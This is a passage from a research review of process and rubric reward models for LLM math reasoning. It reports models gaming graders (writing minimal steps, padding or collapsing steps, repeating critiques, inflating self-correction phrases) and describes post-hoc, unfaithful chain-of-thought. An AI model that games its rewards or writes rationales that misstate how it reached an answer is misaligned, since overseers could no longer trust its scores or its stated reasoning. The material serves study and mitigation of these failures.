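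The model's behavior depended on the grader used in training. With a Skywork grader, it wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. With a Qwen grader, which is designed to detect the first wrong step, it wrote very little, so there were few errors to detect. Accuracy was low throughout, though such a small model was unlikely to solve many AIME problems anyway. The result shows that step scores can rise without better reasoning, but not how much skill a stronger model would lose.

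Before training anything, the researchers also edited existing solutions to see how the scores changed. Rewording a solution usually moved its score by less than 0.1, as it should, since a paraphrase is no better or worse than the original. Inserted errors should have lowered the score sharply, but the Qwen grader missed many of them. It also still gave high scores when a solution was paired with an unrelated question. A model trained against such a grader could earn reward for reasoning that doesn't depend on the problem, which is the failure *RAGEN-2* measures. The Skywork grader usually detected the mismatch but penalized invented steps less strongly.

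*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise finds that these graders give too much credit to plausible but wrong steps. It reports that models are more accurate when the grader they use is trained on comparisons between right and wrong steps instead of on each step separately.

Step scores can also impose their own template. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that added more and more steps when the reward included the average step score, and models that put everything into a single step under another formula. *Stop Summation* (2025) also reports responses shrinking to a single, very long step when rewards were compared with a per-step baseline, which penalized responses with more steps. Its own method uses a per-token baseline instead. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learning to write critiques raised its process reward by repeating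 the same critique, while its outcome reward fell.

### Three rationales with one mistake

A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and then another 60 km at 60 km/h. Is its average speed below 50 km/h? Yes, because the journey takes 2 + 1 = 3 hours, so the average speed is 120/3 = 40 km/h. Three rationales follow.

- The car covers equal distances at 30 and 60 km/h. The average is (30 + 60)/2 = 45 km/h, so yes.
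- Each speed applies to half of the road, and the number halfway between them is 45. That is under 50 km/h, so yes.
- The second half of the road is 30 km/h faster than the first. Half of 30 is 15, and 30 + 15 = 45 km/h, so yes.

Suppose the checklist requires a rationale to use both speeds, note that the distances are equal, state an average in km/h and compare it with 50. All three rationales get full marks, and they would count as diverse if diversity were measured by the number of different wordings, but they all make the same mistake of treating equal distances as equal times.

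| Check | Does it reject the three rationales? |
|---|---|
| The final answer is right | No, because "yes" is right |
| The same checklist with some criteria left out at random | No, because they meet every criterion |
| The average is 40 km/h | Yes |
| The total time is 3 hours | Yes, but it also rejects some valid solutions |
| The rationale doesn't treat equal distances as equal times | Yes |

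One valid reference solution is enough to supply the answer of 40 km/h. Valid references that use different methods also show which intermediate results are optional, while more paraphrases of one reference would add nothing. For example, the average can be found without the total time. The car spends two thirds of its time at 30 km/h and one third at 60, which gives 20 + 20 = 40 km/h. A grader that has seen both methods can require the 40 km/h but not the 3-hour total time. References that make the common mistake are also useful because they suggest the last criterion.

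If the question asked for the average speed itself, a simple answer check would reject all three rationales.

### Tested remedies and proposals

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, come closest to testing diverse references. They had GPT-5 solve each of about 16,000 mathematics problems several times, then write criteria by comparing the solutions that reached the right answer with those that didn't. Some criteria reward standard steps, others penalize known mistakes, and a third type gives a bonus for extras such as an alternative solution.

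They had first checked 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right. A single reward for the whole response doesn't distinguish the right steps from the wrong ones. Their method, SRaR, links each criterion to a step and rewards only the text of that step, relative to the same step in other attempts. It calculates the reward for the final answer separately and adds the two.

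| Qwen3-8B on mathematics | Average accuracy, six benchmarks | AIME 2025 solutions with a right answer and no wrong step | Self-correction phrases per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4% | 4 of 30 | 0.9 |
| Rubric score for the whole response | 69.0% | 10 of 29 | 25.4 |
| Rubric scores for each step (SRaR) | 72.5% | 14 of 30 | 14.8 |

Step-level credit improved accuracy by 3.6 points over a single rubric score. The check for wrong steps is much weaker evidence, since it covers only 30 problems and uses a model as the judge. The comparison varies how rubric scores are applied to steps, not how many reference solutions went into the rubric, so it doesn't show how much diverse references help.

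Self-correction phrases became far more common after training with either kind of rubric score, which Xie and colleagues interpret as a way of inflating the score. They report that repetitive looping fell from 48.1% of responses with whole-response scores to 26.5% with SRaR. But the untrained model already looped in 56.8% of responses by the same measure, so rubric training didn't create the looping. Xie and colleagues also say their design prevents a response from inflating its total reward by gaming the rubric. That seems too strong, because the rubric score still counts toward the total and a step that fools the judge still gains.

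Other work tries to make rubrics fair to several methods. In its instructions for writing rubrics, *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) forbids separate criteria for particular methods, and *RefGrader* (2025) calls for equal credit when different methods reach the same milestone. This addresses the fault in the theatre example, where a rubric built from one solution marked down the other. By contrast, *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) asks for criteria that name necessary intermediate results and equations. Such criteria are easier to check, but they can end up requiring one method if the model writing them has seen only that method.

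Another option is to vary the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every step and scores all attempts at a problem on the rest. The paper presents this as a way to reduce reward hacking and make fixed templates harder to exploit, and tests it on medical and science questions. As the car example shows, this method can't reveal a mistake that no criterion covers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria that an answer must satisfy together, which has the same limitation but is better suited to the partly satisfied criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues found. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins, which could help in the car example if the repair added the missing criterion.

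Combining step criteria with an answer check partly solves this problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which total reward rose while accuracy fell, because the model could earn points for good behavior without solving the problem. Its remedy awards those points only when the answer is right. All three rationales about the car would still earn them. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) warns about such cases on science benchmarks and suggests that training on answers alone encourages models to guess and then verify. The paper calls this a conjecture and recommends penalizing bad methods during training, but leaves the experiment to future work.

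### Reasons that did not lead to the answer

A training set with several explanations for each problem varies the reasons but keeps the answer fixed. Critics could object that this teaches a model to argue for an answer it already has. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls it post-hoc reasoning when a model's answer is determined before it writes the reasoning.

The objection is strongest when whoever writes the explanations already knows the answer, as in STaR's hint step or the persuasion study, whose teachers wrote reasons for a given label. Suppose a model learns four different arguments for "yes" about one picture. On a new picture, it may guess "yes" because it detects a coffee machine, then produce any of the four arguments. The SFT loss would not correct this, because it rewards making the rationale and the answer probable, whether or not the answer depends on the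 rationale. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) treats this as a known risk when models write reasoning backward from an answer.

There is good evidence of the general problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found signs of it in widely used models, some of which changed the facts between versions of a question in a way that supported a biased answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a written rationale is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding how a model reached its answer, and they recommend separate tests of faithfulness. Neither work shows that having several explanations per problem makes the problem of unfaithful reasoning worse.

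A uniform set of rationales offers no protection either. In the letter puzzle, a model trained on a single order of operations got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong. In mathematics, it is normal for an answer to have several valid derivations. Both solutions to the theatre problem lead to 320, and a model can use either one to reach its answer. It matters more whether the answer depends on the rationale the model writes, which one can test by changing Tuesday's takings from 200 to 250 dollars in the model's text and letting it continue. The answer should change to 370 if the model uses its written reasoning, and will stay at 320 if it doesn't.

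*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) gives some support to this reply. It compared models on informal reasoning tasks and tracked how their answers changed as they wrote. Models trained on the reasoning of stronger models often revised their answers and depended heavily on the intermediate steps. Ordinary instruction-tuned models changed their answers less, and their reasoning often justified the answer after the fact. Training on rationales was therefore associated with greater reliance on them, although these models also differed in other ways.

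However, the same study found that reasoning can influence a model's answer and still be unfaithful, misdescribing how the model reached it. The persuasion study also reported that varied rationales made explanations more consistent with the model's answers, but a model that picks its answer first and then argues well for it would also give consistent explanations. To test the objection directly, researchers could train two models on the same problems, one with a single rationale per problem and one with several, then alter an intermediate step in each model's reasoning and compare how often the answers change.
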